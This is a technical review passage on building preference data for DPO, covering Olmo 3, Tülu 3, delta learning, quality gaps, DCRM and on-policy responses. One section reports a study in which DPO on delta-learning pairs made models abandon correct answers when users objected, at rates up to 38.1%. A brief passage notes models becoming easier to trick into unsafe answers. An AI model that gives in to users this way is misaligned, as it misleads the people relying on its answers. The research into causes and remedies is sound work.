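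Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 for everyday chat, combines several recipes. Its preference dataset has 259,922 instructions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximate split.

| Kind of pair | Number | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta learning | 125,000 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
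| GPT-judged | 125,000 | GPT-4.1's winner from a pool of 23 open models | The response GPT-4.1 scored lowest |
| Multi-turn | 10,000 | GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B | GPT-3.5 or Qwen3-0.6B |

For the GPT-judged pairs, Ettinger and colleagues included responses from weak models in every candidate set to keep a clear contrast. For half of the multi-turn pairs, a model wrote follow-up requests to an existing instruction. For the other half, it wrote related questions or paraphrases to serve as earlier turns. The two versions of a conversation differ only in the last response, so the label applies only to that response.

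Programming and precise instruction following each supply about 16% of the instructions, science 13%, WildChat 12%, and mathematics and safety about 10% each.

In development tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score over nine benchmarks was 51.9 before DPO. It rose to 57.6 with delta-learning pairs, 57.4 with GPT-judged pairs, and 60.4 with both. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of pair complement each other. But more than two thirds of the gain from combining them, compared with delta learning alone, came from one benchmark, the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

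Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, uses only the delta-learning recipe, with 200,000 instructions for the 32-billion-parameter model. Few open models reveal their reasoning, so the team couldn't assemble a varied pool of models to generate responses.

### Cost and openness

Judging responses for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, just under four cents per instruction. Lambert prices the smaller human-data contract at around $500,000, about 50 times as much. The prices per label can't be compared, because Lambert doesn't say how many comparisons such a contract buys, and the $10,000 excludes the compute for generating the responses. Still, the difference is large enough to explain why many new teams skip human data.

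Human collection also requires more planning. According to Lambert, developers have to book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. The data arrives in weekly batches, and teams expect to throw away more of the early ones. If the model hasn't visibly improved by the fourth or fifth week, as they hope, they still have to keep collecting data with responses from a model they don't trust. With model judges, a team can rerun the whole process when its model or instructions change.

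Human data is also harder to publish, because vendors' default contracts often forbid it. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The LLM-jp and Olmo teams, by contrast, released their model-generated pairs. Outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI judgments is used to train the latest models.

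However, licences limit what developers can do with model-generated data. Liu and colleagues do not build training data with OpenAI's proprietary models, Claude or Llama, because the terms for these models restrict the training of competing models or add conditions for any model trained on their outputs. They also reject outside datasets if they find that an excluded model helped to make them. This rule would exclude UltraFeedback and Nectar, because GPT-4 judged their responses.

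### Length and style

Larger models tend to write longer responses, and GPT judges tend to prefer longer ones. Ettinger and colleagues found that the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. Adding a judge therefore did little to reduce the bias toward longer responses.

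The team kept chat and multi-turn pairs only if the two responses were within 100 tokens of each other. This made the model's responses much shorter but lowered its post-DPO scores on mathematics benchmarks, where long step-by-step working helps. After reinforcement learning, the model with shorter responses did better. The team suspects that its 7-billion-parameter version made better use of the 8,000-token response limit during reinforcement learning.

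Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why a single pair of models is especially likely to pass on habits like this. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses some feature, such as bullet points, with probability p₁, and the other model uses it with probability p₂. A rule that predicts the winner from this feature alone, and guesses when both responses have it or neither does, has an accuracy of:

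accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p₁ − p₂|

If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, the rule is right 70% of the time, however large the dataset. When the responses come from many models, the chosen one sometimes comes from a model that uses fewer bullet points, so the differences can cancel. The differences won't cancel if better models generally use more bullet points. They may cancel across the whole dataset but remain within mathematics or programming. In that case, the model being trained can learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

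The size of the length bias depends on the models. Qwen3-32B wrote the longer response in 81% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did so in only 44% of its pairs with a 1-billion-parameter one. Responses of similar length can still differ in style. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and boxed answers, of responses to school mathematics problems. It ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for an OLMo 2 pair with little length bias, and every time for another pair of models.

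They then compared three versions of a preference dataset with the same instructions. In the original, many models wrote the responses and another model judged them. In the second, two models from one family wrote the responses, and the larger model's response was always the preferred one. In the third, nine models wrote the responses, and the preferred response always came from a group of models with higher benchmark scores. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks.

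| Model trained | Two models, no judge (average of five pairs) | Nine models, no judge | Many models, judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5, 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral, 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

More varied sources improved three of the four models, even without a judge. The judged data gave the best results throughout, but its responses came from a different set of models, so the judging may not explain all of the improvement.

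These results seem to conflict with those for Olmo 3, where pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B raised the average by 5.7 points. The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the difference. AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended chat, accounts for 44% of Olmo 3's gain, and Curci and colleagues used no benchmark of that kind. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, delta-learning pairs alone lowered Olmo 3's score from 83.2 to 78.6. But they also raised its mathematics score from 65.5 to 79.1, and Curci and colleagues found no comparable gain. Their models were older and mostly smaller, and needed much lower learning rates to avoid severe damage, so the choice of models may also explain the difference.

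### Sycophantic agreement

A model shows sycophantic agreement when it abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Blank and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately. The table shows how often the models switched to a wrong answer.

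| Model | Training after SFT | Gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | None | 12.5% |
| | DPO, full dataset | 31.6% |
| | DPO, GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| | DPO, delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| | DPO, delta-learning pairs with labels swapped | 0.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | None | 11.4% |
| | DPO, original judged data | 7.0% |
| | DPO, same instructions with delta-learning responses | 27.0% |

Olmo 3's rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed about the same, at 33.0%, after reinforcement learning. The delta-learning pairs had the larger effect. The instructions can't have caused the increase, because Tülu 3's original data slightly lowered its rate, while new responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B to the same instructions more than doubled it.

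Nothing in Olmo 3's responses appears to teach models to give in to users. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn. The team found just 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact, and none of these rewards a model for abandoning a correct answer. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 check every pair for agreement with the user's views, which it found in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time.

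Blank and colleagues derive an explanation from the DPO loss, which treats a response's log-ratio, multiplied by β, as its reward. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is:

log(p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x))

Here p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models assign to response y. The reward is high for any response that C is much more likely to write than R is, whether or not the response is good and even if C seldom writes it. Qwen3-32B, whose responses are always the chosen ones, gives in to only 13.6% of challenges, but that is more than 20 times the 0.6% rate of Qwen3-0.6B. A model trained on their pairs can therefore become more sycophantic than either of them, as Olmo 3 did, at 38.1%.

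The formula describes the ideal reward for every possible response, but the dataset contains hardly any cases of giving in, so the outcome depends on how the network generalizes. The formula therefore doesn't explain how neutral text carries the trait.

To test the explanation, the team trained Olmo 3 on responses from 15 other pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same family. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. This figure depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, whose near-zero rate produces extreme ratios. A calculation from the published rates puts the figure at only about 18% for the ten pairs without that model.

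One pair contradicts the prediction. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, but choosing its responses raised Olmo 3's rate to 24.5%, while choosing the smaller model's responses lowered it to 6.6%. The ratio is therefore at best a rough guide when two models have similar rates, and choosing larger models' responses may also raise the rate for other reasons.

Swapping the labels is stronger evidence, because it leaves every instruction and response unchanged. Olmo 3's rate fell from 38.1% to 0.6%, so the contrast between the two sources matters. Swapping isn't a usable remedy, however, because it taught the model to write like the weaker model. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 56.3% before DPO to 39.3%, and much of that drop came from answers that hit the length limit before naming a choice.

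The effect also occurred with six other methods that, like DPO, contrast chosen and rejected responses. They produced rates of 32.4% to 44.5% on the full Olmo 3 dataset. Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses produced a rate of 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

The unwanted behaviour is also hard to remove by filtering the data. Blank and colleagues used a method to find the training pairs most closely linked to a change in behaviour. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but here removing as many as 60,000 had little effect. With training on random samples of the delta-learning data, the rate rose steadily from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 33.0% with 100,000, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset.

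How much more often Olmo 3 gave in after DPO depends on how the user objected. In six of the 17 challenges, the user named a specific wrong answer, and Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. Averaged over all 17, the rate rose from 42.5% to 54.6%.

### The biases of human judges

Human judges can also make a model sycophantic or long-winded through their labels. A judge who likes being agreed with may prefer the response that agrees. Lambert notes that such preferences often fall outside the criteria developers think to give annotators. Judges may also favor long responses and heavy formatting, though developers can detect and correct these biases more easily.

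A developer can test whether judges favour agreement by checking how often the agreeing response wins. The same check showed no such preference in Olmo 3's data, because the problem there came from the choice of models that wrote the responses.

The remedies for sycophancy also differ. For human data, someone other than the person who wrote the instruction can judge the responses, since the writer may reward agreement with their own view. Lambert points out that this is impractical for live conversations, which can't continue until someone has picked a response. For model-generated data, Blank and colleagues suggest choosing models that give in about equally often, or letting a judge select from a large pool. The pool only partly solves the problem, since Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs still raised its rate of giving in from 12.5% to 21.1%. The team attributes the increase to more capable models,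 which tend to be more sycophantic and also write more of the responses that judges prefer.

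## How good each response must be, and how far apart

A developer can improve preference pairs by using better chosen responses or by widening the quality gap between the two responses. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about which matters more. Both used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT. One found that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and the other found that a clear gap between two mediocre responses is enough.

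### Evidence for better chosen responses

Pan and colleagues gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback instructions, scored them with a reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They used DPO to train a model on different combinations of these responses. Before this training, the model's win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

| Chosen | Rejected | Average gap in reward | Win rate |
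|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% when the rejected response was always the worst one. Changing the rejected response had less effect, with win rates between 33.6% and 36.5% when the chosen response was always the best one. Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, but the gap can't explain the whole improvement, because pairing the best response with a high-quality one worked better than pairing a high-quality response with the worst one, even though the gap was less than half as large.

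The gap still had some effect on this benchmark. When only the rejected response changed, the win rate rose each time that response got worse, although Pan and colleagues found no consistent trend across their benchmarks.

They also built datasets that separate the two factors more cleanly.

| Average reward of chosen responses | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
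| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Datasets with the same average reward in the first column have identical chosen responses and differ only in their rejected responses. Widening the gap by using rejected responses with lower reward added 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. Improving both responses added 8.7 points when the gap stayed at about 3.5, and 7.1 points when it stayed at about 1.4. Each extra unit of reward in the chosen response therefore added roughly 2 to 4 points, while each extra unit of gap added less than 1.

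Pan and colleagues also consider a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being trained keeps generating new rejected ones. They show that for small β, this is approximately SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of all the others, and over many samples from the model's own distribution these changes cancel out, leaving only the push toward the chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen responses.

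SPIN also uses the model's own responses as the rejected ones, yet it did much better than further SFT, probably because the model had already been fine-tuned on the preferred responses.

### Evidence that a gap is enough

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes. They first tested this with the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. A small Llama model used an average of 5.9 before this training, and the table shows the average after different kinds of training.

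| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with three headings | 6.1 |

SFT taught the model to imitate the number of headings it saw, but DPO taught it that more headings are better. It ended up turning nearly every word into a heading, even though no response in the data had more than three.

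Their main experiment replaced the responses in Tülu 3's preference data. GPT-4o had picked the original chosen responses from the outputs of a pool of models, including some with 70 billion parameters. In the new data, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 wrote every chosen response, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one. Generating this data used about 6% of the original compute and didn't require a judge. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

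| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | | 57.2 |
| Tülu 3's original data | Several models | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |

The cheap data matched the original, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original's. Relabeling the Qwen pairs with GPT-4o didn't help. GPT-4o agreed on 80.5% of pairs with the rule that the larger model's response is better, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9.

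"Weak" is a slightly misleading description of the best teacher, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its average score was about the same as that of the Tülu model being trained, and it did better on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including competition mathematics, where it scored 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2. Some of the gain could therefore come from ordinary learning from a better model. The results are more convincing where the teacher was worse, as on IFEval. Qwen scored 64.0 on that benchmark, yet training on its responses raised the Tülu model from 71.3 to 78.6.

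Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the rest. DPO raised the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, whereas SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 56.1.

The team paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways to find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses should be. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. Performance after DPO rose with the average rating gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also helped little once the model that wrote them was as good as the one being trained.

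For that last comparison, the team used the best dataset for each chosen model. The 72-billion-parameter model had six possible partners and the 3-billion-parameter model only two, so the larger model had more chances to produce a high score. The levelling off is more convincing because it occurred despite this advantage.

### What the DPO loss rewards

Pan and colleagues also prove a theorem about the model that minimizes the DPO loss, which helps settle whether the chosen responses limit how good a model can become. For a given instruction, let π⁺(y) be the probability that y appears as the chosen response, and π⁻(y) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. The theorem assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent given the instruction.

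Pan and colleagues' proof differentiates the loss with respect to the whole distribution, but considering two responses at a time gives the same result. Take any responses a and b. Pairs with a chosen and b rejected occur with probability π⁺(a)π⁻(b), and pairs with the opposite label occur with probability π⁺(b)π⁻(a). The loss is lowest when the model's odds that a beats b match the odds in the data:

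odds = π⁺(a)π⁻(b) / (π⁺(b)π⁻(a))

In DPO, the logarithm of the model's odds is the margin inside σ:

β log(π(a) / π₀(a)) − β log(π(b) / π₀(b))

Setting this equal to the logarithm of the odds in the data gives an equation in which each side is a term for a minus the same term for b. One distribution can therefore satisfy the equation for every pair of responses at once:

β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) = log(π⁺(y) / π⁻(y)) + constant

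Solving for π gives the optimum:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (π⁺(y) / π⁻(y))^(1/β)

SPIN's formula is the special case in which the rejected responses come from the reference model.

The independence assumption fits delta learning well, because two models respond separately to the same instruction, but it fits Pan and colleagues' own experiments less well, because they chose both sides of each pair by ranking the same five responses. If a Bradley–Terry judge with reward r compares two responses, a and b, from one source, the odds that a is chosen over b in the data are exp(r(a) − r(b)), and the same argument gives the RLHF solution. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.

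### Do the chosen responses set a ceiling?

Suppose there are only three possible responses, A, B and C, with qualities of 1, 2 and 3. The reference model writes the rejected responses, and a better model writes the chosen ones.

| | A | B | C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and rejected responses | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Chosen responses | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
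| Optimum with β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 2.72 |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The ratios of chosen to rejected probability are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. With β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by these ratios gives exactly the distribution of the chosen responses. With β = 0.5, the ratios are squared, to 0.16, 1 and 6.25. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the squared ratios gives 0.08, 0.3 and 1.25, and dividing these by their sum, 1.63, gives the probabilities in the table. The optimal model's responses are now better on average than the chosen responses.

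Pan and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO, and illustrate this with β = 1. But they trained their models with β = 0.1, where the optimum goes far beyond the chosen responses, so their formula doesn't support a ceiling at the average quality of the chosen data.

The model can improve even when the chosen responses are worse on average than its own. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for A, B and C, for an average quality of 2.3. The chosen responses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for an average of 1.9, and the rejected ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an average of 1.5. Even with β = 1, the optimum gives C a probability of about 0.78 and raises the average quality to 2.7. The model improves because C is three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, although it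 is less common in both than among the model's own responses.

The experiments support the same conclusion. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model won 17.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but the Tülu model trained on its responses won 36.1%. Pan and colleagues got almost the same result, 36.5%, from their best responses, though Geng and colleagues used about six times as many instructions.

DPO is limited by which responses its data covers. If only the rejected source produces a response, DPO's optimum gives that response a probability of zero. If neither source produces it, no comparison guides its probability.

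As with SPIN, the exponent 1/β also amplifies accidental differences between the two sources, such as how often they use emojis. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so small values of β don't produce the extreme results in the table.

### Why the useful part of a gap can win out

The gap between two responses contains both useful and accidental differences. Geng and colleagues prove that the useful ones can outweigh the accidental ones in logistic regression, a much simpler setting. Each model there is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and it classifies an input as yes or no depending on which side of a boundary the input falls. A model is more accurate the closer its direction is to the true one.

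Two teachers label each input, and training moves the student toward the stronger teacher's answer and away from the weaker one's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. When they disagree, the student moves. Its average movement is along the difference between the teachers' directions:

average update ∝ stronger teacher's direction − weaker teacher's direction

The difference between the stronger and weaker teachers points partly toward the truth, because the stronger teacher is closer to it. This holds even if both teachers are worse than the student. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but random errors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the teachers' errors rarely reinforce the student's. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs would help in a space of more than 2,000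 dimensions. However, training has to stop in time, because a student that moves too far takes on the teachers' errors.

This assumes that errors are random, which may not hold for language models. Models trained on similar text can share errors and tendencies, so training a student on the difference between two models' responses may reinforce a fault it already has.

### Why the two studies disagree

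The choice of benchmark explains much of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues emphasize AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues average. The table shows Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback results on all five of their benchmarks. The first two columns of numbers show the gain from improving the chosen response and from worsening the rejected one. The last two show the total change from the model before DPO.

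| Benchmark | Chosen: low to best | Rejected: high to worst | SFT on the best responses | DPO, best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | +10.7 | +2.9 | +23.1 | +23.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +6.1 | +3.5 | +10.3 | +15.4 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | +3.4 | +2.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +1.1 | +1.4 | +2.7 | +3.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | +0.9 | +1.4 | −0.2 | +3.1 |

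On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the chosen response matters far more than that of the rejected one, and SFT achieves nearly all of DPO's improvement. A model can evidently do well on this benchmark by imitating good chat responses. On school mathematics and following precise instructions, worsening the rejected response helps slightly more than improving the chosen one. SFT does not improve MMLU or IFEval scores, while DPO raises both by about 3 points. Averaging over many benchmarks like these would make the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses look more important than it does on AlpacaEval 2.

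This explanation is incomplete, though. Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4,603 instructions from OpenAssistant's second dataset and found that the chosen response mattered more on all five benchmarks. Improving the chosen response added 5.8 points on IFEval, while worsening the rejected response added only 0.2.

The quality of the responses relative to the model being trained may explain that result. The low-ranked OpenAssistant responses had an average reward of −7.0, compared with −4.9 for the low-ranked UltraFeedback ones. Training the model to prefer these OpenAssistant responses to the worst ones lowered its IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5. Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the one being trained.

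However, they found that improving the chosen responses stops helping much once those responses are about as good as the trained model's own. Pan and colleagues saw no such levelling off on UltraFeedback, where moving from high-ranked to the best chosen responses still added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. This may be because even the high-ranked responses were worse than the Tülu model's own, but Pan and colleagues don't report a reward for the model's own responses, so their results can't confirm this.

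The two studies also measured quality differently. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best response to each instruction, while Geng and colleagues compared whole models by their average ratings. Picking the best of five responses improves the data more reliably than switching to a stronger model, which doesn't write the better response every time. The reward model's preferences may also partly overlap with those of the AlpacaEval judge, which would exaggerate the benefit of its top-scoring responses on that benchmark. Pan and colleagues got better results when they selected responses with their reward model than with a language-model judge, which supports using it to select data but doesn't show that its scores measure quality alone.

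Together, the results suggest that good chosen responses matter most when the model can still gain a lot by imitating them, as in open-ended chat. When it has little left to gain from imitation, the contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters more. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that good chosen responses and moderate gaps between the two responses both help.

### When a gap does not help

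In Geng and colleagues' experiments, two of the 21 Qwen pairs made the Tülu model worse than it was before DPO. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Training lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. The team suspects this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good behaviour.

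Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem with Olmo 3. Judged pairs built from uniformly strong responses didn't improve the model until the team added weaker responses to restore the contrast. SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B made the model worse, but DPO that preferred those responses to weaker ones from Qwen3-0.6B improved it.

A large difference between two models isn't always enough to make their responses useful for training. Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the instructions that its developers had used for DPO. The original judged responses raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while responses from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Yet across the models they trained, those trained on single-pair data distinguished chosen from rejected responses about 27 percentage points more accurately during training. This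 higher accuracy without improvement on the tasks suggests that the models relied on superficial features to recognize the chosen responses.

This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' result for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where Qwen pairs raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 from the original judged data. Length may be part of the reason. The chosen response was usually longer in Curci and colleagues' Qwen pairs, but in Geng and colleagues' best dataset the rejected responses were longer on average (777 tokens compared with 709), perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the limit. A model could not do well on that dataset by simply preferring longer responses. But other features must matter too, because Curci and colleagues also got poor results from OLMo 2 pairs whose responses differed little in length.

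A model that is better on average can be worse in a particular respect. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to trick into unsafe answers than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training on pairs of their responses lowered the Tülu model's score for resisting such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. Tülu 3's own preference data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the choice of models explains only part of the drop.

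In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Training it to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's worked about as well as training it to prefer correct solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 to incorrect ones. But SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the model worse.

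Lee and colleagues then used a single model to write both solutions in each pair and varied whether each was correct. The model being trained scored about 71.1% on mathematics before DPO. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised this to 73.0%, but every other combination also helped, including preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. A simpler explanation could also be that DPO on these problems helps a little whichever solution is preferred. The experiment had no comparison with random labels to distinguish between these explanations.

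Selecting pairs by reasoning quality gives better evidence that it matters. A judge rated how well each step of a solution followed from the one before, and the team kept the 5,000 pairs whose solutions differed most in this rating. Training on these pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500.

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), which covers reasoning and search tasks, the larger model in each pair was right more often, but the final answers distinguished the two responses in only 18 to 24% of cases. In most of the others, both answers were wrong. Training on responses from one pair of search models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly worse at multi-step questions.

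### Measuring the useful part of a gap

Huang and Goyal calculate DCRM, their distance-calibrated reward margin, for each pair:

DCRM = (σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − ½) / (e + p + 1)

r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so the numerator grows with the quality gap. The denominator measures the total difference between the responses. The edit distance e is the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one response into the other, and p is the difference between the log-probabilities the reference model gives the two responses.

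Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a p of 100. Its DCRM is about 0.01 / 501, or 0.00002. Another pair has a smaller reward gap of 0.03, but an edit distance of only 200 and a p of 40. Its DCRM is about 0.0075 / 241, or 0.00003. The second pair scores higher because a larger share of the difference between its responses is a difference in quality.

Across the datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. The benefit of higher DCRM levelled off at high values. Pairs of Llama 2's own responses had about four times the DCRM of judged pairs from Gemma and Mistral, and about ten times that of pairs in which Gemma's response was always the preferred one.

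The team then used DCRM to choose pairs from responses they already had. The table compares AlpacaEval 2 win rates for these pairs with those for the original pairs.

| Model trained | Source of responses | Original pairs | Highest-DCRM pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | The model itself | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| | Mistral | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| | Gemma and Mistral | 14.1% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | The model itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
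| | Mistral | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| | Gemma and Mistral | 20.0% | 24.5% |

When the responses came from a single source, both methods chose from the same five. DCRM added about 2 points in three of these four cases and almost nothing in the other. The comparison for Gemma and Mistral combined is less fair, because the original pairs used only one response from each model, while DCRM could choose among several.

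The exact formula for DCRM may not matter much. With Llama 2's own responses, leaving out the reward gap cut the win rate to 14.8%. Leaving out the edit distance raised it to 24.0% but gave worse results on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, so it isn't clear whether including edit distance helps. Edit distance also tends to grow with length, so DCRM favours pairs of short responses.

DCRM doesn't take the quality of the chosen response into account, so a pair of poor responses can score as highly as a pair of good ones. Given Pan and colleagues' results, a developer who uses DCRM should probably also set a minimum score for the chosen response, as the LLM-jp-4 team did for its pairs.

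## Whether responses should come from the model being trained

Many developers collect responses from the model being trained, because how good the responses must be, and how far apart in quality, depends on what that model already writes. Lambert calls this an important assumption behind preference data collection but notes that the need for it isn't well documented. In one experiment, replacing outside responses with a model's own tripled the improvement for one model, cut it by more than half for another, and made a third model worse.

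### What counts as on-policy

In reinforcement learning, data is strictly on-policy only if it comes from the most recent version of the model. PPO comes close because it generates new responses throughout training. Lambert explains that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

| Who wrote the response | Strict sense | Loose sense |
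|---|---|---|
| The model as it is now | On-policy | On-policy |
| The SFT model from which preference training started | On-policy for the first update only | On-policy |
| An earlier model from the same family | Off-policy | On-policy |
| Another developer's model | Off-policy | Off-policy |
| A person | Off-policy | Off-policy |

*P²-DPO* (2026), which concerns models that read images as well as text, defines a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability. A person's response can therefore be on-policy, and so can another model's, especially if SFT taught the reference model to imitate that other model. But a fixed threshold doesn't suit long responses. If a model gives each token of its own 200-token response a probability of 0.6, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. The average probability per token is a more practical measure.

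The same paper argues that DPO learns almost nothing from a chosen response that the reference model finds extremely unlikely, because the response's log-ratio becomes huge and the gradient vanishes. This is wrong at the start of training, when the model and the reference model are identical and every log-ratio is zero, but it can become true soon afterwards. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token chosen response by 0.25. The log-ratio is then 50, and if the rejected response's log-ratio is still zero, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to below 0.01. The log-probability of unlikely text has more room to rise, and much of the rise may come just from the model learning the other writer's style.

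### The case for the model's own responses

A model's own responses contain the mistakes it actually makes. If it often invents references, some of its responses will include them, and a judge can reject those responses. Rejected responses from a much weaker model may instead contain mistakes, such as broken grammar, that the model being trained hardly ever makes.

In RLHF, the reward model scores only responses from the model being trained, so it may be less accurate if it learned from other models' responses. The benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests a related kind of match, in which the reward model is built from the same line of models as the language model in training (the paper's meaning of "on-policy"). Four reward models that matched in this way scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but PPO training with them gave nearly equal results, from 59.5 to 60.4. Reward models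 from a different line, or trained on different instructions, also did well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several responses, but they gave worse results in PPO.

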